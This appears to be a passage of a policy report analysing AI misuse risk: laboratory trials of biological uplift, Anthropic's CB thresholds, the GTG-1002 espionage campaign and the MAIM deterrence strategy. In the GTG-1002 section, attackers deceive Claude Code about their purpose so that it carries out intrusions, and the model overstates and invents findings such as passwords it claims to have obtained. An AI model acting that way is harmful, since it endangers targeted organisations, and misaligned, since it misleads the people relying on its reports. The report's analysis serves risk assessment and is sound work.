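A few people and groups have had both the skill and the wish. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who hated modern technology, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years as the Unabomber. Bruce Ivins, who worked in American biodefence, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei attributes this to a lack of ability.

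The cult fits the argument least well, because an organisation can recruit skills that its leaders lack, so no single member needs both the motive and the skill. The existing protection is therefore weaker than a count of murderous biologists would suggest, and AI probably adds less for an organised group than for a loner.

Amodei worries less about a model that recites facts about biological weapons than about one that could lead an average person through weeks or months of work, finding out what had gone wrong and suggesting fixes as technical support would. He argues that ideologically motivated terrorists might have the patience for this, as the 9/11 hijackers did. In 2023 sceptics told him that everything a model knew about biological weapons was already on Google. He replies that some key steps and a great deal of practical know-how were never there.

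An experiment can test part of this claim by comparing people who have AI with people who don't:

uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it

Until 2025 the evidence came mostly from exercises on paper. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In the same period, Amodei said that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. But people who can write a better plan may still be unable to carry it out, and Amodei expected a patient AI helper to make the difference when lab work failed.

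### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

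Participants could attend up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and five tasks, which together stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety rules. They received a goal for each task but no method, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

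The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help someone who had already bypassed the safeguards.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

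Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in individual skill.

| Measure | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, counted directly | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

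An uplift of 1 means no effect. The first two rows describe the same outcome but fall on opposite sides of 1, because the pooled model takes into account that the AI group did better elsewhere.

### Both "no effect" and "large effect" remain possible

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If three more in the AI group had completed it, the uplift would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. Since so few people could have reversed the result, it doesn't tell us much about the technology.

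The researchers had planned for far more successes, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, who forecast 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

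There are signs that AI did help. People in the AI group were more likely to get through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The pooled model gives an 85.5% probability that the uplift on a typical task is above 1. (Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, which calls for some caution, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar answers.)

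Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The heaviest AI users did no better at growing cells. On one task that required exact answers, the models often gave wrong ones.

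The data are compatible with slight harm, no benefit, or an uplift of up to about 2.6-fold on each task. They are evidence against a much larger average uplift for novices using the models of that summer. Amodei's "doubling" is inside the interval for a typical task, and his "tripling" is just outside it. But his figure concerned a different kind of measurement, so it does not strictly conflict with the trial's results.

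The conditions of the trial could have made the risk look smaller or larger than it is. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and nobody could study the tasks at home. A determined person with more time might get more help from the same model. On the other hand, the trial provided the laboratory and materials, some tasks were simplified, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Real attackers would also have to work in secret.

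### What happens over several tasks

A modest uplift on one task might become a large one over a whole project, since somebody who fails at any stage fails altogether. The following calculation is only an illustration. If a project consisted of five independent tasks, and AI multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, the total uplift would be

1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 5.4

With the lower end of the interval, 0.74, the same calculation gives about 0.2, meaning that AI would make success about a fifth as likely. With the upper end, 2.62, it gives more than 120.

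If 1,000 people each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, the expected number of successes would be 0.01. With AI, it would be 0.002 at the bottom of the range, 0.054 in the middle and more than 1.2 at the top. The bottom and middle figures would hardly change a government's plans, but the top one would be an emergency.

Real tasks aren't independent, mainly because people who are good at one tend to be good at another. If the same 10% of people can pass each of two tasks, and AI raises this to the same 14%, then the share who pass both also rises from 10% to 14%. The uplift is still 1.4, not 1.4 squared. Three independent tasks with Hong and colleagues' estimated uplift of 1.42 each would give a combined uplift of about 2.9, but their model puts the three-task core sequence at 1.32.

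A chance of success also can't exceed 100%. More than half of the internet group could already grow cells, so AI could not have multiplied that figure by 2.62. AI's help is also uneven, whereas the two ends of the range assume that it is equally bad, or equally good, at every stage. A model that gives excellent advice on four tasks and misleading advice on the fifth may leave its user no better off, because the fifth becomes the bottleneck. Nobody knows how uplift accumulates over a complete project, and no ethical trial could measure it directly.

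### Better results on screens

AI appears to help novices much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. The review calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed.

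Some models can now do such tasks without the novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on problems that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In the same study, a small OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to carry out a routine procedure successfully. If robots take over more of the handling, the clumsiness of novices like those in the 2025 trial will protect us less, although a rogue user would still need access to a robot.

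The gap between a model's answers and a user's results in the lab depends partly on whether the user knows when to doubt the model. An expert who receives a wrong answer may notice it and ask a better question, while a novice may spend a week acting on it. Hong and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their result, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners. If that is right, the first dangerous uplift will go to people who already have some of the skill, and trials of novices will detect it late.

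Published laboratory trials lag behind the models of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* appeared seven months after Hong and colleagues' paper and still relied on their trial for the effect on novices at the bench. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or lasted only a short time. The 2025 result therefore applies to models that are several generations old. It doesn't show that current models are harmless, but better test scores don't establish that laboratory work has improved either, since most of the forecasters had already drawn the wrong conclusion from such scores once.

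In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors explains why such trials are rare. The study cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes running a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests in between can be trusted.

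That schedule works only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial result. A company can do so while the model runs only on its own servers. Once it has published the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy with the safeguards stripped out, so a worrying result six months later would come too late for the company to tighten them.

### Precaution without proof

Developers have had to decide before such evidence is available. In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it under stronger safeguards. Participants in the trial used the same model without the filters, and the effect on the core sequence was too small to detect.

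Anthropic's precaution may therefore have been early, but it was still defensible. Let p be the chance that a model really gives dangerous uplift, L the loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C their cost. Ignoring imperfect safeguards, they are worth having if

p × L > C

If L is 1,000 times C, this holds whenever p is above 0.1%. A trial with nine successes can't bring anyone's estimate down that far. For a more drastic step, such as refusing to release a model, L might be only five times C. Then p would have to be above 20%, and a good trial could change the decision.

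Anthropic's threshold for this kind of danger is CB-1, which concerns weapons that already exist. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. Many participants in the 2025 trial had roughly that level of technical background.

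*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's thresholds, records that in April 2026 the company thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July, and by autumn it had made the same judgement about Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, in its *Transparency Hub*.

In the summary of its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed assessment it calls this difficult to say with full confidence and describes the rating as conservative. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. On a test of practical virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while the experts who took the test averaged 0.22. Anthropic plans to drop a third test because a high score may not mean that the resulting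 design would work. All three tests are done on a screen, and tests of this kind overestimated laboratory success in 2025.

Because of the rating, Anthropic uses filters to check biological requests as they arrive, pays outsiders who find ways round the filters, and guards the model's weights against theft. Most customers get Fable 5.1, the version with tighter limits on biology and cybersecurity, while vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1. Vetting is an attempt to find out what the user wants, so it brings intent back into a system built on capability. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

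OpenAI took a similar course. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition.

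OpenAI's definition compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet of 2025. A new model's uplift can depend on which baseline is used. If earlier models have raised an attacker's chances from 1% to 3%, and the next model raises them to 4%, its uplift is 4 against the old baseline and 1.3 against the most recent one. The older baseline is better for measuring how much AI has contributed in total, because it captures the combined effect of many small increases. The recent baseline is more informative for deciding whether to release a particular model, provided the earlier models remain available to attackers.

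Precautionary ratings have a drawback too. When a developer treats every strong model as past the threshold, outsiders can't tell from the ratings whether the danger has grown since the previous release. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place. That saves effort, but knowing how far a model is past the threshold would help in judging whether last year's filters are still good enough.

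### Replacing a world expert

CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold, concerns new weapons and more capable users. A shortage of leading specialists now limits the development of such weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of those specialists.

Anthropic has not said that any model crosses the CB-2 threshold, but it has become less sure that its models fall below it. In June it said its judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

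Much of the evidence is the opinion of a few experts. They worked with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that only a few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With a panel this small, replacing one or two reviewers could change the results, and it is hard to know whether the third chemist asked the wrong questions or was the only one to recognize how little the answers offered.

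A second exercise tested more directly whether AI could replace experts. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

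That looks uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario. It still places the model below the threshold because the model produces few new ideas, judges strategy poorly and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers found guesses presented as figures, and plans that sounded optimistic until somebody challenged them. Users who knew enough to object got a corrected plan, while others carried the error forward, a difficulty the novices of 2025 shared.

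The definition of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the threshold used to be about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. In the newer wording, which ConductAtlas links to the card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, the threshold is whether the model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new threshold is easier to test, but a model could help a competent team a great deal and still fall short of it. Anthropic's remark about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers describes a similar case.

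No laboratory trial bears on CB-2. The co-author who wrote for METR expects studies of expert teams to be considerably harder than the novice trial, because experts are harder to recruit, success at something new is harder to define, and the research itself could be dangerous. The co-author favors starting to develop such studies now, and having companies build their safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

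### GTG-1002: attackers who already had the skill

Misuse of AI in computer attacks is better documented, because the attacks have happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) announced one on 13 November. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002.

SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence". The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic claimed that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, from finding targets to collecting the stolen data.

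Taken at face value, this is a different kind of uplift from the one in the biology trial. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, but only if the AI does its share as well as they would have. Anthropic acknowledged in its full report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. People have to spend time checking such claims. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

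Outside security specialists questioned the account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that companies normally release when they expose a hacking campaign, such as the network addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Others use these traces to search their own systems and check the story. Without them, nobody outside could confirm who was responsible or how much the AI had done by itself. Some specialists also doubted that attackers could get such dependable work from a model that regularly frustrated ordinary users. The figure of 80 to 90% is also ambiguous, because it could refer to hours, commands or stages, and the rest may have contained the most important decisions.

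These doubts are more about how much was automated and who was responsible than about whether anyone misused Claude. Anthropic had an interest in a dramatic story about powerful AI, but it was also admitting that its safeguards had failed for a time.

If Anthropic identified GTG-1002 correctly, the group's members had skill, money and a motive before they used Claude, and the model mainly saved them labour. The case therefore does not show that AI turns novices into experts. Espionage also suits AI better than biology does, because the whole operation takes place on computers and the attackers lose little when an attempt fails. A group that tries 30 targets can tolerate 25 failures, a margin that someone who depends on a single long laboratory project does not have.

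The campaign is no longer an isolated example. The entry for the 2025 report in Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, also lists a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, with 37 labels of the same type as GTG-1002. That number depends on how hard Anthropic looked as well as how much misuse there was. It also covers only what the company could see on its own service, so it would not include a rogue user who ran a freely available model on a private computer.

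## Military dominance: the Superintelligence Strategy

A state that wants to misuse AI already has much of what a rogue user lacks, including laboratories, factories, an army and time. The bigger question about states is therefore whether one with far better AI could dominate every rival at once.

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called a lead of that size a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. That is a high bar. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union took control of eastern Europe. The United States may have had a decisive advantage and chosen not to use it, or it may have had too few bombs to win. A rival can't easily tell those cases apart beforehand, so it has to plan for the worse one.

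In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a plan for deterrence around this fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and they think it could give a state one of two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, but they could still answer with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat their nuclear forces too, and only this second kind of advantage clearly meets Bostrom's definition.

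### Four routes to dominance

Amodei's national security adviser asks whether the new country could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence operations or manufacturing. Each involves some thinking, which AI speeds up, and some work that has to wait for machines, materials or people:

total time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + time for everything else

Suppose a new missile interceptor needs four years of design, two years of flight tests, and four years to build the factories and fill the orders. Doing the design work ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 6.4, and instant design would still leave 6. A better designer might save more time by needing fewer tests or choosing a weapon that existing factories can make, but that depends more on the quality of the ideas than on the speed of thinking.

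An AI's thinking speed helps with weapons only until they have to be tested and produced. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI, and expects AI research to make the drones better and quicker to produce. But the drones still need parts, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that many states depend on Chinese manufacturers for the key ones. They also point out that the inventor of a weapon may not benefit most from it. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used tanks more systematically in the Second.

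Cyber operations depend least on the physical world. An AI system can search for software flaws as fast as it can run, and operators of power grids and water systems often leave known flaws open for years because they can't interrupt the service. An attack can also do lasting damage, since a destroyed transformer may take years to replace. The speed advantage disappears against computers with no network connection, because an attacker has to reach them through a person or a piece of equipment. It also doesn't help an attacker occupy a country after causing a blackout.

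Influence operations depend on how quickly people form relationships and opinions. Amodei fears a personal AI agent that gets to know somebody over months or years and shapes all of their opinions. Copies of the agent could work on a hundred million people at once, but they could not fit a year-long relationship into a week. This method seems better suited to influencing a government's own citizens than a rival's, because a rival can ban the product when it notices the campaign.

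Manufacturing is probably the slowest route to start, but it could eventually determine how the others turn out. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, because chips let it turn money directly into labour. That labour can design a steelworks but can't pour steel, so the country also needs robots, mines and power stations. If it began with 1% of a rival's industrial output and doubled its own every year while the rival's stayed constant, it would catch up in six to seven years. If robots could build more robots fast enough to double output every three months, it would catch up in about 20 months. Nobody has run an economy like that, so any figure for the doubling time is a guess.

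The most advanced AI chips are made mainly in Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Chinese invasion of the island could reverse the West's lead in AI, since China spends heavily on its own chip industry and would suffer less from losing Taiwan's supply. A country with the best models could therefore lose its advantage because it lacked the chips to run them.

### How a short lead could grow

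These delays matter less if the leader is many years ahead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the Strategy, doubt that either superpower could get that far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems.

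"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Together they could do as much thinking as a million people, although they would have to share chips and wait for experiments to finish. Even if research became only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at today's pace.

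A five-year lead in AI could bring an enormous advantage in cyber operations but still not world domination, because the leader would have to turn that lead into equipment before its rivals reacted, and they might well react early. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as artificial general intelligence gets closer.

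### Why a rival would sabotage the project

If Beijing learned of an American project to start a recursion, it would have a reason to stop the project whether or not the Americans kept control of the result. Losing control would endanger China along with everybody else, and keeping it would leave China at the Americans' mercy. An American promise to use the system peacefully would hardly change Beijing's reason to stop the project.

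Such thinking has precedents. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed attacking the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons before it became too strong, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this motive into a deterrent, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project, and this expectation should deter it from trying. The rivals' options form an escalation ladder.

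| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, spying on staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

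Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states already live under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because large AI projects are so easy to damage. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could attack before it was finished. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might mistake careful sabotage for bad luck.

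Superintelligence Strategy would deliberately keep this vulnerability. It follows the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. States would similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They would build them far from cities, tell each other which actions would lead to which responses, and allow inspections. An AI inspector might examine a site and report only whether it complied with the rules, to protect the owner's secrets.

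MAIM is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan for democracies to gain predominance in powerful AI and use it to contain autocracies. By MAIM's logic, that plan is close to the kind of project Beijing should sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same objection to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which satellites could easily spot in the desert.

### Does the threat deter?

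*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a reply published in the same month by the research organisation RAND, evaluates the Strategy's proposals. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its main objection to MAIM, which is that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try to complete it.

A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let V be the value of winning, C the cost of the project, q the chance that rivals stop it, and P any punishment beyond the loss of the project. A state that cares only about its expected gain will try if

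(1 − q) × V > C + q × P

If winning is worth ten times the cost of trying and there is no further punishment, the state will try unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If its rivals would also inflict harm equal to 20 times that cost, a 30% chance of sabotage is enough to deter it. MAIM therefore works much better with the most severe punishments on its escalation ladder, which also bring it closest to war.

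Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research. Ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Rivals could also push it towards safer methods by directing their threats at the most dangerous ones. These are real benefits, but they provide delay and information more than deterrence.

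Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion itself. They add that red lines can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. But a national blackout is easy to recognise, whereas research becomes automated gradually. If AI does 90% of the work and people approve the rest, the research is not fully autonomous, but a worried rival would be foolish to wait until it is.

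David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to act before the recursion began, based on a guess about the other side's plans.

Jason Ross Arnold raises the related problem that states can't see one another's progress clearly. A state might spread its work over many sites or hide it among ordinary AI services. Suppose one data centre in 20 hosts a dangerous project, and an intelligence agency flags 80% of the dangerous sites but also 10% of the harmless ones. About 70% of the flagged sites would be harmless. If inspections reduced the share of harmless sites flagged from 10% to 1%, that figure would fall to about 19%. Inspection therefore seems the most valuable part of the Strategy,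 but states would have to accept it before they trusted each other.

Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead states to attack too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also say that races to superintelligence carry these dangers with or without MAIM, which is largely true. Still, a doctrine of preparing for sabotage could make states readier to use it, and its supporters need to show that it prevents more attacks than it encourages.

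Another disagreement is over whether MAIM depends on knowing who carried out an attack. Wildeford questions the parallel with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is meant to stop a project, so it works even if nobody knows who did it. That may be enough for the saboteur, but the victim may blame the wrong country and strike back at it. The Strategy itself warns that AI makes cyberattacks harder to trace, which raises the risk of escalation between great powers.

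The deterrent also requires leaders to believe in the danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the first premise of the argument a probability of about 70%. According to the analysis, China's awareness of what AI can do is likely to grow, but Chinese officials may find talk of decisive advantages too speculative.

Recent wars have shown that states will attack this kind of infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists says that data centres, fibre-optic networks and undersea cables have become potential targets in Ukraine and Iran, and cites an account of Iran's decision to target Amazon's data centres. But those countries were already at war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is also an imperfect precedent because Iran, unlike China, had no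 nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Choosing to race

A state's decision also depends on how much it fears losing control of its own system. RAND has modelled the race as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risk of going faster. Suppose speeding up raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and its chance of causing a catastrophe by 5 points. The state will speed up unless it considers the catastrophe more than six times as bad as victory is good. If the added risk is 20 points, the threshold falls to 1.5 times.

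Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept such odds if they thought the alternative was defeat. They contrast this with the caution of Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead only after calculations had put the risk below that. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a recursion, because there is no established theory of how such systems behave.

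### Stolen models and smuggled chips

A rival could erase much of a leading state's advantage without sabotage by stealing the weights of its models. If the leader is 12 months ahead and the rival steals each new model two months after completion, the effective lead falls to about two months plus the time the rival needs to get the copy running. But a rival with a fifth as many chips could run only about a fifth as many copies at the same speed.

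A company can lose its model's weights to insiders as well as hackers. A foreign government might pressure a researcher visiting their home country, or an employee might release a model because they think everybody should have it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving access only to people who need it, watching for disloyal staff, and letting governments share what they know about hackers and job applicants. A company could also announce that it had hidden a backdoor in its weights, whether or not it had, to make a thief afraid to use them.

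Superintelligence Strategy proposes protecting model weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders, but not the best intelligence services. Stopping those services could take years, and it would mean isolating staff and driving away Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Better protection could even make sabotage more likely, because it would be the only option left to a rival that can't copy a model. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing the weights of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a superpower, since nobody could take them back from terrorists.

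The other main barrier in "Superintelligence Strategy" is control of AI chips, which the paper proposes governments treat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence recording each chip's buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. These checks would expose a company that bought chips legally in one country and secretly sent them to another.

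The chips could also be designed to limit smuggling. A chip can time signals from several known points to work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. It could shut down if it left the permitted area, require regular permission to keep working, or connect only to approved chips. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some smugglers would get round these measures, and aim only to reduce the number of working chips smugglers obtain.

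Chip controls can slow a rival state's next model, but they are a weaker defence once a terrorist group has a stolen model's weights. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips in a few places, so missing shipments matter and inspectors know where to look. Running a stolen model for one small group takes far fewer chips.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the claim that the leader in AI could dominate everyone else. A country with a *second-strike capability* can survive a surprise attack and still destroy its attacker, usually because some of its missiles are on submarines or mobile launchers that the attacker can't find. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader in AI would have to eliminate its rivals' second-strike capability.

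Suppose a country has 12 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker's chance of locating one does not depend on whether it has located the others.

| Chance of locating each submarine | Chance of locating all 12 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

If an attacker has a 95% chance of locating each of 12 submarines, which would be exceptionally good, it still has a 46% chance of missing at least one. If each submarine it locates also has a 10% chance of escaping destruction, the chance of eliminating all 12 falls from 54% to 15%.

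The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, for the reason Cox gave about threat and vulnerability. A breakthrough in sensors might work against every submarine or against none, so a 95% chance that it works would also be a 95% chance of finding the whole fleet. But the attacker could not rehearse the full operation, so its leaders would have to rely on an estimate, and they could lose their own cities if it were wrong.

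In theory, missile defence could stop the surviving warheads. If 40 remained and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each one, about four would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 1.5%. With a 99% chance for each warhead, the chance of stopping all 40 would be 67%. The United States tried to develop such a shield in the 1980s through its Strategic Defense Initiative, but failed despite heavy spending. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that even if a superintelligence designed a shield that worked, how fast the country could build it might still depend on its existing industry.

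"Superintelligence Strategy" lists several ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence: a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, the ability to locate every mobile launcher, elaborate deception that confuses an enemy's commanders, and much better missile defence. Amodei adds influence operations against the people who run nuclear weapons. He concedes that none of this may be feasible and that deterrence may hold, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. Both list possibilities without estimating how well any of the methods would work.

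Others are more doubtful. IAPS argues that a country can protect its nuclear command systems from a disabling cyberattack by cutting them off from outside networks. It also considers a more exotic plan, in which tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions, but thinks this would probably leave dozens of warheads available for retaliation. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about AI's effects on deterrence, especially in the industry, and gives the Strategy as an example.

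Public evidence is limited on both sides. According to the Federation of American Scientists, there are few if any real cases of AI-supported decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear crises to learn from. Governments keep most of what they know about submarine detection secret, and some major safety assessments leave the subject out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report on the readiness of 24 countries, calls military use an important part of AI safety but does not cover it.

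Based on public information, a fully disarming attack looks unlikely to succeed soon against a country with many submarines, but looks easier against one with a small arsenal in known places. But a country may feel threatened long before such an attack would work. It might respond by building more warheads, putting them on higher alert or letting junior officers launch them, each of which raises the chance of an accident.

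AI can also make nuclear war more likely without helping anyone find submarines. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) describes an early RAND paper on the subject, which described it as improbable that machines would start a war by themselves. The paper's greater concern was that AI would encourage people to take terrible risks. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe the report. The Federation of American Scientists fears that AI will leave such officers less time to think and give them advice they are more inclined to trust.

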